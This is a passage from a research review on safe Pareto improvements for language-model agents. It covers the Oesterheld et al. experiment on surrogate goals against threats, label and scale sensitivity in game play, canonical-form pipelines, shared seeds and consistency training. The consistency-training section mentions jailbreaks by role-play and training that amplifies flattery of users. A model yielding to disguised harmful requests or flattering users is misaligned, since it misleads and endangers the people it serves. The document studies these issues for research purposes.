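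The "largest gap" column in the first table can overstate the effect of scale, because the highest of ten rates will exceed the lowest even if scale has no effect. To see how large a gap chance would produce, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For four models, no shuffle gave a gap as large as the real one, and for Claude very few did. But a rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that chance alone would give Claude a gap of about 5 points, so its observed gap of 8 overstates how much scale changes its average rate. Grok's gap of 64 points is too large for chance to explain much of it.

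Scoring errors are also unlikely to matter much. If a model gave three unreadable replies in a row, the program recorded a defection. The researchers set a limit of 2% on how often this could happen in a run, and it never happened with Gemini.

The earlier study is harder to judge. With 40 games per setting, a cooperation rate could easily be off by 8 points if those games varied as much as Claude's did in the later study. The weak and inconsistent pattern for Claude 3.5 Haiku may be only noise. Newer models have replaced all three that Huynh and colleagues tested, and Grok 4.20, the most sensitive model in the later study, has successors too. The later study does show that scale sensitivity persisted beyond one generation of models. But it used mostly small, cheap models answering without written reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier model would play if it worked through the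 payoffs first.

### Labels, order and layout

Every SPI in the style of the Demand Game renames actions, so it would be useful to know how much an action's name and position affect choices by themselves. The payoff-scaling studies cannot measure this, because defecting is always Option A in them and cooperating is always Option B. A model that picked B 70% of the time because of a bias toward the letter would look fairly cooperative. A constant bias could not explain why a model's choices change with scale, but a bias that determines the choice only when the model has trouble with the numbers could.

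The same problem affects *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). *Cheap talk* is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and commits nobody to an action. Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Harmony, with or without a short message before each move. Across 19,200 games, agents changed their action from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them.

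Without messages, two of the models usually alternated between A and B for all ten rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B did this in 92% of its sequences and Granite 3.3 8B in 83%. They did so even in Harmony, where A is the dominant action. Qwen chose A there only half the time and earned 2.4 points per round out of a possible 5. With messages, it chose A 94% of the time and earned 4.7.

Without messages, Qwen chose A 44% to 50% of the time in all four games, so it is another model that could look robust only because its choices barely depend on the game.

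Lorè and colleagues always labelled the options A and B, listed them in that order and gave the payoffs in the same sequence. For the games with the most switching, they did not run versions with the labels swapped, the options reversed or the payoffs rearranged, and they call this "an unresolved robustness question".

They argue that a simple preference for one letter cannot explain the alternation, since it would make an agent stick to that letter. A tendency not to repeat the last letter could explain it. Swapping the labels would not reveal this tendency, because it applies equally to both letters. Testing for it would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds, perhaps by giving the actions new names each round.

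One of their follow-up experiments comes closer to changing only the presentation. They replayed recorded games up to a given move, changed only the latest piece of text, and read off the model's probabilities for A and B. Adding a line of unrelated facts, such as that the sky is blue and seven is odd, lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 7 percentage points compared with no text. Presenting the same line as a message from the other player raised the expected rate by 8 points.

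Letting players actually exchange messages adds actions to a game. The new game is therefore not isomorphic to the original, and an agent may play the two differently without violating Assumption 2. The line about the sky, by contrast, adds no actions and no information about the game. The models tested are small and from older generations, and stronger ones may not be affected by such a line. Still, the result shows that text can affect play even when it contains no information about the agent's incentives.

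Even a small bias of this kind could use up the margin of an SPI. Suppose an agent picks the first option on the list in 5% of runs, whatever the payoffs, and otherwise plays as it should. If "dare" comes first in the default game and second in the transformed game, the agent dares 5 percentage points less often in the transformed game. That is the entire margin in the Chicken game where only the clash changes. Principals can avoid this error by keeping the options in the same order, but they cannot keep the same names if the new actions are different from the old ones.

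Robinson and Burden swapped the letters, which removes a preference for a letter from the average but not from either version alone. A principal whose agent plays once gets only one version, so the preference can still affect the result.

### Adding a dominated action

Qwen's play in Harmony and GPT-4's cooperation with friends in the Prisoner's Dilemma count against the first half of Assumption 1, that agents avoid strictly dominated actions. Testing the second half requires comparing the same game with and without such an action, which none of the experiments described so far does. The derivation for the Demand Game depends on the second half.

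The Demand Game itself would make a good test. One group of agents could receive the full game, with four actions per country, and another only the armed corner. If the assumption holds, both groups choose DM equally often and neither chooses an unarmed action. But a commission may like DM better because DL is also available, which psychologists call the decoy effect. The effect is common in people, and language models may have picked up something similar from text that people wrote. RL could also act as a decoy for RM, and the two effects might cancel out, so the test should also remove DL and RL one at a time.

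If agents demand one time in six in the smaller game, such a test would need nearly 1,000 independent plays of each version to detect a change of 5 percentage points in the larger one by the usual statistical standards. It would also need a control for the added text, because an extra action lengthens the prompt and, in the Demand Game, introduces talk of invasion. Either the talk of invasion or the extra length might change play. Adding text about the color of the sky was enough to change Qwen's play.

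## Experiments on threats against a surrogate goal

Unlike the experiments discussed so far, Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment attempted to carry out an SPI. They gave language models the surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money, and measured whether the models gave in to threats to burn money as often as they had originally given in to ordinary threats. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. With two more elaborate methods, the rates nearly matched, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences that could matter to a principal.

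### The scenarios

The dataset contains 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person the model works for. In one, David owns a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants to sell him an expensive listing in its online directory. David has already declined, and he knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumors about his restaurant. A ScamCo representative then phones him with a threat. In the default version, ScamCo will spread the rumors unless David buys the listing. In the surrogate version, it will instead burn as much of its own money as the rumors would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

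GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, based on 12 examples and topics ranging from unwanted pop-ups to genocide. It wrote each one as a short program that prints all three versions, so that only the threat changes between them. People then reviewed every scenario twice and corrected most of them.

In one example that the researchers gave GPT-4, Beta Airlines wants Miami International Airport to lower its landing fees by $30,000. The airline could cancel its flights to Fairbanks, which would cost it $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. The surrogate threat is to burn $100,000 instead. An agent with the right surrogate goal has to treat this as a loss of $6.5 million, because the airline could have done that much harm for the same money. If the agent counted only the $100,000, it would still agree to a $30,000 reduction, but it would refuse a demand for $1 million that it should take seriously.

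The agent can work out the comparison because the text mentions the flights and the cost of canceling them. David likewise knows about the possible rumors before ScamCo calls. A real threatener might threaten to burn money without mentioning what else it could have done, leaving the agent to guess.

### Models that give in to anything

Before adding a surrogate goal, the researchers had to find out how the models responded to threats by default. One problem was that some models seemed inclined never to give in. That may or may not be sensible, but a model that refuses every demand already treats default and surrogate threats alike.

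The other problem was that models sometimes gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake a pizza. Even strong models often gave in to these as much as to the default threats. Such a model would also have passed the main test, since it would give in to a threat to burn money as readily as to a threat to spread rumors. But anyone could extract money from its principal by making a pointless threat.

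Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this behavior comes from the training data. People rarely make pointless threats, and a threat that looks pointless often isn't. If somebody demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread otherwise, they probably have some reason to think the other person would mind. A model trained to predict text might therefore reasonably predict that the other person will pay.

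The researchers solved both problems with a long prompt. They instructed the models to maximize the user's expected utility, give in to highly effective threats, and never give in to ineffective ones. Their examples included a kidnapper whose demand the model should meet and a protester it should ignore, who threatens to stop watering his houseplants. They used two versions of the prompt, one requesting written reasoning and the other only an answer.

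With this prompt, the models gave in to some default threats and not others, so there was a pattern to preserve. The experiment tests whether a method can make a model treat surrogate threats as it treats default threats. Because the pattern is partly a product of the prompt, the experiment provides little evidence about how often the same model would give in if a company deployed it with ordinary instructions.

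### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method used a single prompt to explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one. The model was to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to change nothing else about its behavior. Short labeled examples helped it distinguish surrogate threats from other events. A robber who will burn all his money unless he gets the keys is making a surrogate threat, but someone who threatens to spend money on ice cream is not, and neither is a person whose mail has caught fire with $1,000 inside.

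Usually one would also show the model some complete, correct responses. Oesterheld and colleagues decided against this because the correct response is random and differs between models. If a model gives in to a threat 25% of the time, one could show it four examples, one of giving in and three of refusing. But it is unclear whether the model would learn the right frequency from these examples, and other models would need different ones.

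The researchers' next method split the task into three steps, each in a separate context, so that the model could not see the text of the earlier steps:

1. *Detect.* The model decides whether the text contains a threat by somebody to burn their own money.
2. *Translate.* If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener makes a more natural threat at the same cost. It leaves everything else alone, including any hints that the threatener might be bluffing.
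3. *Respond.* The model receives the rewritten text, or the original if it detected no surrogate threat, along with the usual prompt for threats.

In one example of a translation, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless her publisher spends another $300,000 on promoting her books. The model rewrites this as a threat to leave the publisher, which would also cost her $500,000. In the last step, the model sees only the threat to leave. If detection and translation were perfect, the model would give in to surrogate threats with the same probability as to default threats, because it would be reading a default threat in both cases. The method is therefore a simple case of translating a game into a canonical form.

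In a variant of this method, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to do the translation. They used the paired threats from 71 scenarios as examples and kept the other 30 scenarios for testing.

The last method fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the whole task, without separate steps. The researchers collected the model's reasoning and decisions in response to default threats, then trained it to produce the same text in response to the corresponding surrogate threats. For example, the model might learn to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumors. This worked surprisingly well, though the researchers had thought it could confuse the model. The reason may be that the two versions of a scenario are so similar. They also trained the model on default threats, to keep its responses to them the same, and on refusals of pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios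 for training and 32 for testing.

The researchers also tried training GPT-3.5 on responses from GPT-4. GPT-4 gives in to threats at different rates, so they had to discard some of its responses to match GPT-3.5's rates. For example, if GPT-3.5 gives in to a threat 2 times out of 10, they would keep 2 responses that give in for every 8 that don't. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better, although developers often improve a model by training it on a stronger model's output. This may be because the aim here was to preserve GPT-3.5's behavior rather than improve it.

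### Measuring a match

For each scenario, the researchers compared 20 responses to the default threat without the surrogate goal and 20 responses to the surrogate threat with it. If x̄ and ȳ are the shares of responses that give in, and sₓ² and sᵧ² are the sample variances, their estimate of the squared difference between the true probabilities is

(x̄ − ȳ)² − sₓ²/20 − sᵧ²/20.

The last two terms correct for sampling noise. Suppose a model gives in to the default threat 6 times and to the surrogate threat 10 times. The observed difference is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. Subtracting the correction of about 0.024 leaves 0.016, which is equivalent to a shift of about 13 percentage points instead of 20. If the model gives in 6 times in both cases, the estimate is −0.022.

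The experiment can't reliably detect a shift of 3 points in every scenario, which would give an average of about 0.001. If a model gives in 30% of the time in every scenario and some method reproduces this perfectly, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the average over 101 scenarios at about 0.006 to either side of the estimate. An average of 0.006 corresponds to a shift of nearly 8 points, more than the 5% tolerance of the Chicken game in which only the clash changes. With the fine-tuned model's 32 test scenarios, the interval would extend to a shift of about 10 points. The intervals would be narrower for a model that almost always gives in to some threats and almost never to others.

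Squaring also hides the direction of a shift. A method that makes an agent 5 points more yielding gets the same score as one that makes it 5 points more stubborn, although the first error hurts Bob and the second hurts Alice. The average signed difference would be a useful second measure, and in the example above, the same data would give it to within about 3 points. The researchers report a signed difference only for pointless threats.

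### Results

The table below summarizes the results Oesterheld and colleagues report. The last column gives the approximate change in how often a model acted to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Surrogate threats match default threats | Default threats unaffected | Pointless threats | Change outside threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Poor | Inconsistent between models | A bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
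| Three steps | Close second | Very good, estimates below zero | Good | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning on the whole task | Best | Very good, estimates below zero | Generally good | About 9% |

Fine-tuning the translator did not change the overall pattern of results for the three steps. Estimates below zero can only come from noise, so they are what one would expect from a method that changes little or nothing.

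The ranking of the top two methods is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which is also the model with the least usable three-step results. It refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results, which the researchers grayed out in their charts. Translation requires writing a realistic threat, which developers may have trained the model to avoid. If so, the missing scenarios are probably the nastier ones rather than a random selection. For the stronger models, the researchers compared the three-step method only with the single prompt, and the three-step method clearly worked better.

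A refusal during translation would also be a problem, because the researchers told the translator to copy the text unchanged if it could not translate it. The responding model would then see a threat to burn money, together with instructions to ignore threats that do not harm the user. The same would happen if the detector missed a surrogate threat. These errors make the agent less likely to give in. If it should give in 30% of the time but 5% of surrogate threats get through untranslated, it gives in only 28.5% of the time. Bob would hardly notice the difference, but it would be enough to make the ads a better threat for Alice.

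### Side effects

A surrogate goal should matter only when somebody makes a threat. Otherwise the agent might waste its principal's resources, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes to protest against capitalism. To test for this, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them somebody plans to burn the money, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. Some include the word "threat" to try to mislead the model, as when a bush fire threatens a house with money in it.

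The three-step method does best here because, if the detector finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text and responds as it always would. The fine-tuned model has no such safeguard. In this test the researchers also gave it the single prompt, so its 9% is not due to fine-tuning alone.

The researchers also used standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness to check whether the surrogate goal made the models worse at unrelated tasks. The three steps and fine-tuning had little or no effect. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but it did not hurt the similarly capable GPT-4. So a principal can't assume that a stronger model will handle the added instructions better.

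None of the methods had much effect on which statements about goals and personality the models agreed with, although GPT-4 refused to answer far more of them with the single prompt. Refusals limit this test too, because the researchers could use only the 197 statements, out of 2,200 drawn, that every combination of model and method answered.

### Why the single prompt failed

Two of the single prompt's failures are relevant to other SPIs, and the clearer one concerns default threats. The researchers told the models to respond to these threats exactly as before, but the models responded differently once their prompt explained surrogate goals, even though the text of the threats had not changed. Any SPI that principals carry out by explaining it to their agents could have the same problem. For example, if Alice has never heard of Bob's surrogate goal and threatens to run ads, Bob's agent may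 be more or less likely to give in than it was before.

The other failure is that the models gave in to surrogate threats too rarely or too often. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, because it also knows that refusing won't harm the user. This is like the worry that Alice's and Bob's commissions will get bolder once nobody has an army. The single prompt's poor results are consistent with this worry, but they are not good evidence for it because the squared difference does not show which way the models erred.

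Another possible explanation is that the single prompt contained conflicting guidance. The usual prompt for threats includes an example in which one agent demands that another submit to it for ten years, and threatens to waste its own resources on useless actions otherwise. According to the prompt, such a threat has no material impact and the model should ignore it. This example nearly fits the definition of a surrogate threat. The researchers added that the instructions about the surrogate goal take precedence, but a model given the single prompt still had to follow those instructions despite the contrary example. In the three-step method, this conflict never arises if the first two steps work.

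Some models also misunderstood the goal, taking "burning money" as a metaphor for wasting it. They therefore gave in to some pointless threats, which do waste money. The researchers noticed this in the models' written reasoning and clarified in the prompts that they meant burning real banknotes. A model with this misunderstanding might follow its surrogate goal perfectly and still let anyone extort money from its principal by threatening to make a pointless purchase. A test that compared only default and surrogate threats would not catch the mistake.

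A model could detect, translate and respond in a single chain of thought instead of in separate contexts. Comparing the two versions would test whether a model is less likely to give in when its context shows that a threat is harmless. The instructions would be nearly the same, but in the single chain the original threat to burn money would still be in context when the model responds. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this comparison interesting but did not run it. Their study therefore supports the three-step method as a whole without showing how much of its success comes from keeping the contexts separate.

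### What a real threatener could do differently

The study tests a property that the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *concession equivalence*. An agent has this property if, for any demand, it is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal. The two threats may cost the threatener the same amount, as in the study, or their costs may have some other fixed ratio. For example, if threatening to burn $100 is as effective as threatening to buy $105 worth of ads, the threatener gets some compensation for the risk that the surrogate goal is not real.

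The Center points out that an agent can have this property without any broad change to its preferences. In the three-step method, for example, the model that responds has no preference about burned money. A threatener therefore can't verify the surrogate goal by examining that model's preferences. It would have to check the whole procedure, including how well the detector and the translator work.

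Concession equivalence has to hold for any demand, but the study tests only one per scenario. The researchers built in options to vary the threat's size and the threatener's tone, and to have the threatener argue that the burning of money should matter to the target, but they did not use these variations in their reported results. A threatener would have good reason to use all of them and to look for the scenario in which the agent gives in most easily, so a low average over the 101 scenarios offers little protection.

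A threatener could also combine threats against the original and surrogate goals, as Baumann warned when he introduced surrogate goals. If the two goals overlap, a single threat can target both, as a death threat against Alice would if her surrogate goal were to prevent murder. Burning banknotes avoids this overlap, but Baumann adds that a threatener who wants to make the biggest possible threat might still threaten both goals separately. He suggests that a surrogate goal with no upper limit might be safer than one that is either met or not. Burning money has no such limit, since the threatener can always offer to burn more. None of the 101 scenarios includes a combined threat, so the study does not test whether the detector and translator would handle one.

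The agents in the study also have only two options, to give in or not, so it is obvious which response to the surrogate threat corresponds to which response to the default threat. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which it isn't obvious. Bob might answer a negative ad campaign with positive ads of his own, but that response has no clear equivalent if Alice is only going to burn her money. Similarly, a default threat against Bob may draw in a third party who would act differently if Alice burned her money instead, because that wouldn't affect them.

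In such cases the correct behavior is hard even to define, so one can't train a model on it or measure how far a model departs from it. The researchers suggest instead measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. This would also include the threatener's choices, which the study omits because its threats are fixed text. Whether a threatener would choose to burn money when it could run ads remains untested.

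### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned them in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. There seems to be no replication on newer models yet. Newer models may refuse fewer translations and fall for pointless threats less often. They may also be better at recognizing that a surrogate threat is harmless, which could make the single prompt work better or worse.

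The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out an SPI later, whether they suggest SPIs where these would clearly help, and whether they can tell if a given proposal is an SPI. It plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents. These tests cover what models understand and recommend, but a model could do well on them without giving in equally often to default and surrogate threats.

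In the Center's experience so far, current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. This impression is informal, but it is a reason for caution about any method that relies on explaining the idea to the agent. It is less of a concern for the three steps, because they don't require explaining surrogate goals to the model that decides whether to give in.

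## Building agents that treat equivalent games alike

The three-step method rewrites one kind of threat as another before the agent responds. Developers could do the same for whole games by translating every version of a game into one canonical form and showing the agent only that form. The agent would then resemble the reader of the book, except that a language model would choose the action.

Write C(x) for the canonical form of a description x, and D for the model that decides. The agent plays

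action = Tₓ(D(C(x), s)),

where s stands for the random numbers used in sampling, and Tₓ translates the chosen action back into the terms of x. If two descriptions have the same canonical form, D receives the same text for both. D can then be as sensitive to wording as any ordinary model, because the wording never changes. But the translation has to be reliable in both directions.

### From a prompt to a canonical form

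In the Demand Game, the steps would be as follows:

1. *Extract.* A model reads the prompt and writes out the actions and the payoffs that the agent is supposed to act on, including the pretended −3.
2. *Remove strictly dominated actions.* Ordinary code deletes DL and RL from the original game, and nothing from the unarmed one.
3. *Normalize.* For each player, the code subtracts the lowest payoff and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. In both games −3, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
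4. *Sort.* The code tries every order of the actions and keeps the table whose numbers come first when read row by row, as in a dictionary. Demanding becomes action 1 in both games.
5. *Decide.* A model sees this table in a fresh context and picks an action.
6. *Translate back.* Action 1 becomes DM in the original game and DL in the unarmed one.

Normalizing payoffs has to come after removing dominated actions. Payoffs in the full Demand Game range from −5 to 5, so normalizing first would turn a payoff of −3 into 0.2 in that game but into 0 in the unarmed one.

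| Step | Influence it removes | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Story, tone, format and language, and the model's own dislike of war or burned money | Misreads a payoff or drops context that matters |
| Remove dominated actions | Decoys | Deletes a real option because of a misread payoff |
| Normalize | Unit and zero point of the payoffs | Distorts all payoffs if the highest or lowest is wrong |
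| Sort | Names and positions of the actions | Numbers interchangeable actions differently for different agents |
| Decide in a fresh context | Knowledge that a clash is harmless | Ignores information the agent should have used |
| Translate back | None | Picks the wrong counterpart, or finds none |

Extraction is the hardest step. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, built a system that turns a written description into a game tree, which shows who moves when and what they know when they move. Giving a language model worked examples was not enough, especially when players cannot see everything that has happened, so the system first identifies the points in the game that a player cannot tell apart. It then writes the tree as code for Gambit, a game-theory program, and debugs that code.

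This difficulty also affects a game as simple as Chicken. A tree has to show one driver moving first, with a note that the other driver doesn't see the move. If the extractor omits the note, the code will run without errors but describe a different game, in which the first driver can dare and count on the second to swerve.

Later steps can make a small error larger. Suppose the extractor reads the unarmed clash as 0.1 instead of −3. Demanding then beats refraining whatever the other side does, so the code deletes RL and the agent always demands. An agent that made the same misreading but lacked this code might still refrain sometimes. Reading −3 as −2.9 would do less harm. The normalized payoffs would be 0, 0.59, 0.80 and 1, and rounding to one decimal place would restore the correct table. But rounding also merges games that differ slightly, and some payoffs will always lie close to a rounding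 boundary.

Translating the agent's reply to a canonical threat back into a reply to the actual threat is easy when the agent can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that translation would take another step if the agent could, for instance, send a message to the police. The agent's reply would then have to become a sensible message about the actual threat.

The pipeline also changes how the agent plays the default game. Claude 4.5 Opus agreed with itself in Battle of the Sexes far less often when given the bare matrix than when given a story. An agent that reduces every game to a matrix could treat all versions of this game alike and still fail to agree in most of them. The SPI would then improve on a default that the pipeline had made worse. A principal could avoid this by translating the transformed game into the default story, as the three-step method does with threats,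 and leaving the default game unchanged. This works if the principals know in advance which default game each new game replaces.

### Averaging over labels

An agent can become indifferent to labels without any translation of the story. Suppose a model demands in 30% of runs when the prompt calls demanding "Option A" and refraining "Option B", and in 10% of runs when the letters are swapped. Before each run, the agent's code ignores the letters in the prompt and flips a coin to assign new ones. The agent then demands with probability

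½ · 30% + ½ · 10% = 20%,

whichever letters the original prompt used.

With more actions, let p(a | Γ) be the probability that the model picks action a in game Γ. The average over all N relabelings σ is

p̄(a | Γ) = (1/N) · Σ p(σ(a) | σ(Γ)).

Relabeling the game before the agent sees it only reorders the terms in the sum, so the average stays the same. This holds however biased the model is, so nobody has to measure the bias. The agent needs only one run, because picking one relabeling at random gives the same probabilities as running all of them and averaging. Robinson and Burden averaged over both letterings in their results, but this agent does so each time it plays.

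The same method works for the order of the options. Two actions can be lettered in two ways and listed in two orders, which makes four versions. Five actions have 14,400 versions, but the agent still needs only one of them.

A network's architecture can also build in this symmetry, so that relabeling the input only relabels the output. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) cites one such design, NfgTransformer. NfgTransformer works on games in normal form, so it could replace the model that decides but not the one that reads the prompt.

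Averaging can hurt agents that use labels to coordinate. Two agents that always pick the first option will match every time in Schelling's word game. If each shuffles the list separately, they will match only half the time. They could avoid this by using the same public random number for the shuffle.

An agent can use subtraction and division to convert every payoff scale to the same range. It then doesn't need to average over the scales, which can't all be given equal weight because there are infinitely many.

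No such formula exists for stories, and nobody can list them all. A developer could have a model paraphrase each prompt 100 times and average over the paraphrases. However, paraphrases of the armed story will still mention soldiers, unlike those of the unarmed one, so the two averages can differ. Relabeling works because every starting point leads to the same complete set of labelings. The agent could instead discard the original story and draw a new one from a fixed collection. The original would then have no influence if the agent had extracted the game correctly, which is again the hardest step.

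### Sharing the random draw

Matching probabilities protect a principal only on average. The agent can also make its individual choices match by using the same *seed* in both games. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws.

Suppose the agent demands with probability p in the default game and q in the transformed game. It takes a number u between 0 and 1 from its seed and demands if u is below the relevant probability. If p and q are equal, it makes the same choice in both games. If p is 30% and q is 33%, its choices differ only when u falls between them, which happens 3% of the time. If it drew a separate number for each game, they would differ 43% of the time. Only one of the games is played, so the agent must fix its seed before anyone knows which one it will be.

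Giving a language model the same seed for two different prompts doesn't achieve this. One different token early in its reasoning can lead to a different argument, and from then on the shared random numbers apply to unrelated choices. With a canonical form the prompts are identical, so the same seed gives the same answer if the computer reproduces its calculations exactly, which commercial services don't always guarantee.

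Alternatively, the agent's code could run the model many times on each prompt to estimate p or q, and use the seed only for the final choice. Even with 400 runs per game and a true probability of 30% in both, the two estimates would typically differ by 2 or 3 percentage points, so the final choices would differ about 2 or 3% of the time.

An auditor could use the seeds to find out what would have happened in the default game. Before playing, Alice and Bob each publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their seed, which hides the seed but prevents them from changing it. Afterwards they reveal their seeds, and the auditor reruns both agents on the default game. Bob might try thousands of seeds and choose one that makes his agent demand, so Alice should contribute a random number to his draw after he publishes his fingerprint, and he should do the same for hers.

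### Training models to be consistent

A pipeline controls the model's input, whereas *consistency training* changes the model itself so that it answers alike when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of it on models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, records the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar internal activations on the two prompts.

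On one set of harmful requests disguised by role-play and similar tricks, BCT cut the share Gemini answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests mixed disguises from the training data with new ones. But after the training, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

The approach suits SPIs because it doesn't need a correct answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that it assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and that it can make a model consistently unsafe if the model doesn't. For an SPI, the clean prompt would describe the default game, and default play is by definition the standard to match.

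But a principal also needs the model to ignore framings that were not in its training data. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to ignore one kind of cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B", then tested them on that kind and five others, including a planted earlier answer and misleading examples. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried a method that matches attention patterns (AttCT) and one that matches answer rates (RMCT).

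The table shows how often a wrong cue made a model give the cued answer to a question it otherwise got right:

| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

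Every method worked much better on the trained cue than on the others. RMCT transferred best, although on Gemma this was partly because the model had become more likely to answer D. With BCT, Llama followed misleading arguments for wrong answers 74% of the time, up from 51%, an increase that the averages don't show.

The training worked less well when the cue was moved. Gupta and colleagues trained the models with the cue before the question. When they put it at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the cue's effect. Training BCT with cues in several positions helped when the cue was at the end of the prompt but, for Llama, halved the benefit when it was at the front.

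Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is a problem for negotiating agents, which should ignore whether a threat is harmless to their principal but not whether the threatener is bluffing. An agent trained to ignore the first may learn to ignore the second too. A developer would have to include pairs of prompts in which the answer should change, and test the agent on both these and pairs in which it should stay the same.

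Other studies give mixed evidence on how well consistency transfers. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of tasks. Whatever the method, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40–57% of performance. A method that penalizes differences between the answers to different wordings achieved the smallest differences for both Llama models on held-out data from the training tasks, but it lost this advantage on the new tasks. Training on varied wordings, one at a time, mostly worked as well or better.

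*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Training a model toward the majority answer across several prompt formats improved agreement, even on formats that were not in the training data. The majority answer would be the wrong target for an SPI, although it makes sense for questions with a right answer. An agent that makes a demand under three of ten wordings would learn to refrain under all ten, which changes its default play.

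The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. A model that reads enough innocuous facts about a person may start to answer as that person. They used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to resist this, using only facts about Hitler, and the model also stopped adopting 43 other personas. But when they tried to stop responses that resemble frustration after repeated rejection, all three methods that match internal states made the behavior worse.

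Training for consistency can also change the behavior it was supposed to preserve. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows that this training suppresses some kinds of misbehavior and amplifies others, especially flattery of the user. So a principal should measure default play before and after training, and include default threats in the training data, as Oesterheld and colleagues did.

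None of these studies tested strategic games, but RMCT looks like a natural fit for them. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally have trained a model to match its probability of giving in to a default threat. They explain that computing this probability is infeasible when the model reasons in writing first, because it could write so many different arguments. RMCT estimates probabilities from samples instead. For each question, Gupta and colleagues drew 128 answers with the cue and 128 without. The reward for an answer with the cue is

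r = −(p̂ − p₀)(y − p̂),

where p̂ and p₀ are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, and y is 1 if this answer is the cued one and 0 otherwise. If the cue makes the answer too common, giving it lowers the reward, and if the cue makes it too rare, giving it raises the reward. A developer could replace the cued answer with "give in" and the cue with the surrogate threat. The target would then be the agent's own rate, so the method wouldn't require the agent to give in always or never.

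### How many tests are enough

Neither a pipeline nor training gives a guarantee by itself, so somebody has to test the finished agent. The tester can run it on both versions of a game with a shared seed and count a mismatch whenever the choices don't correspond. If the true mismatch rate is m, the chance of no mismatches in 300 independent trials is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when m is about 1%. So if all 300 trials match, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single mismatch would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

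If the agent draws new random numbers each time, the tester has to compare rates instead. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates near p, with n runs each, is

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)/n).

For rates near one half and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is about 2,100.

| What the tester wants | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| Mismatch rate below 3%, no mismatch seen | 99 |
| Mismatch rate below 1%, no mismatch seen | 299 |
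| Mismatch rate below 0.18%, no mismatch seen | About 1,660 |
| Rates near 1/6 compared to within 3 points | About 1,200 |
| Rates near 1/2 compared to within 3 points | About 2,100 |
| Rates near 1/2 compared to within 1 point | About 19,200 |

The 0.18% figure is the tolerance calculated earlier for a scheme that prevents only a clash that happens once in a thousand plays. A bound on mismatches also bounds the total variation distance, so the tester can add the two agents' bounds and compare the sum directly with the tolerance.

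Comparing rates is harder than it looks from the table. If the observed difference is 1 percentage point and the margin of error is 3 points, the true difference could be 4 points. If the true difference is zero, a tester needs about 5,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 3 points.

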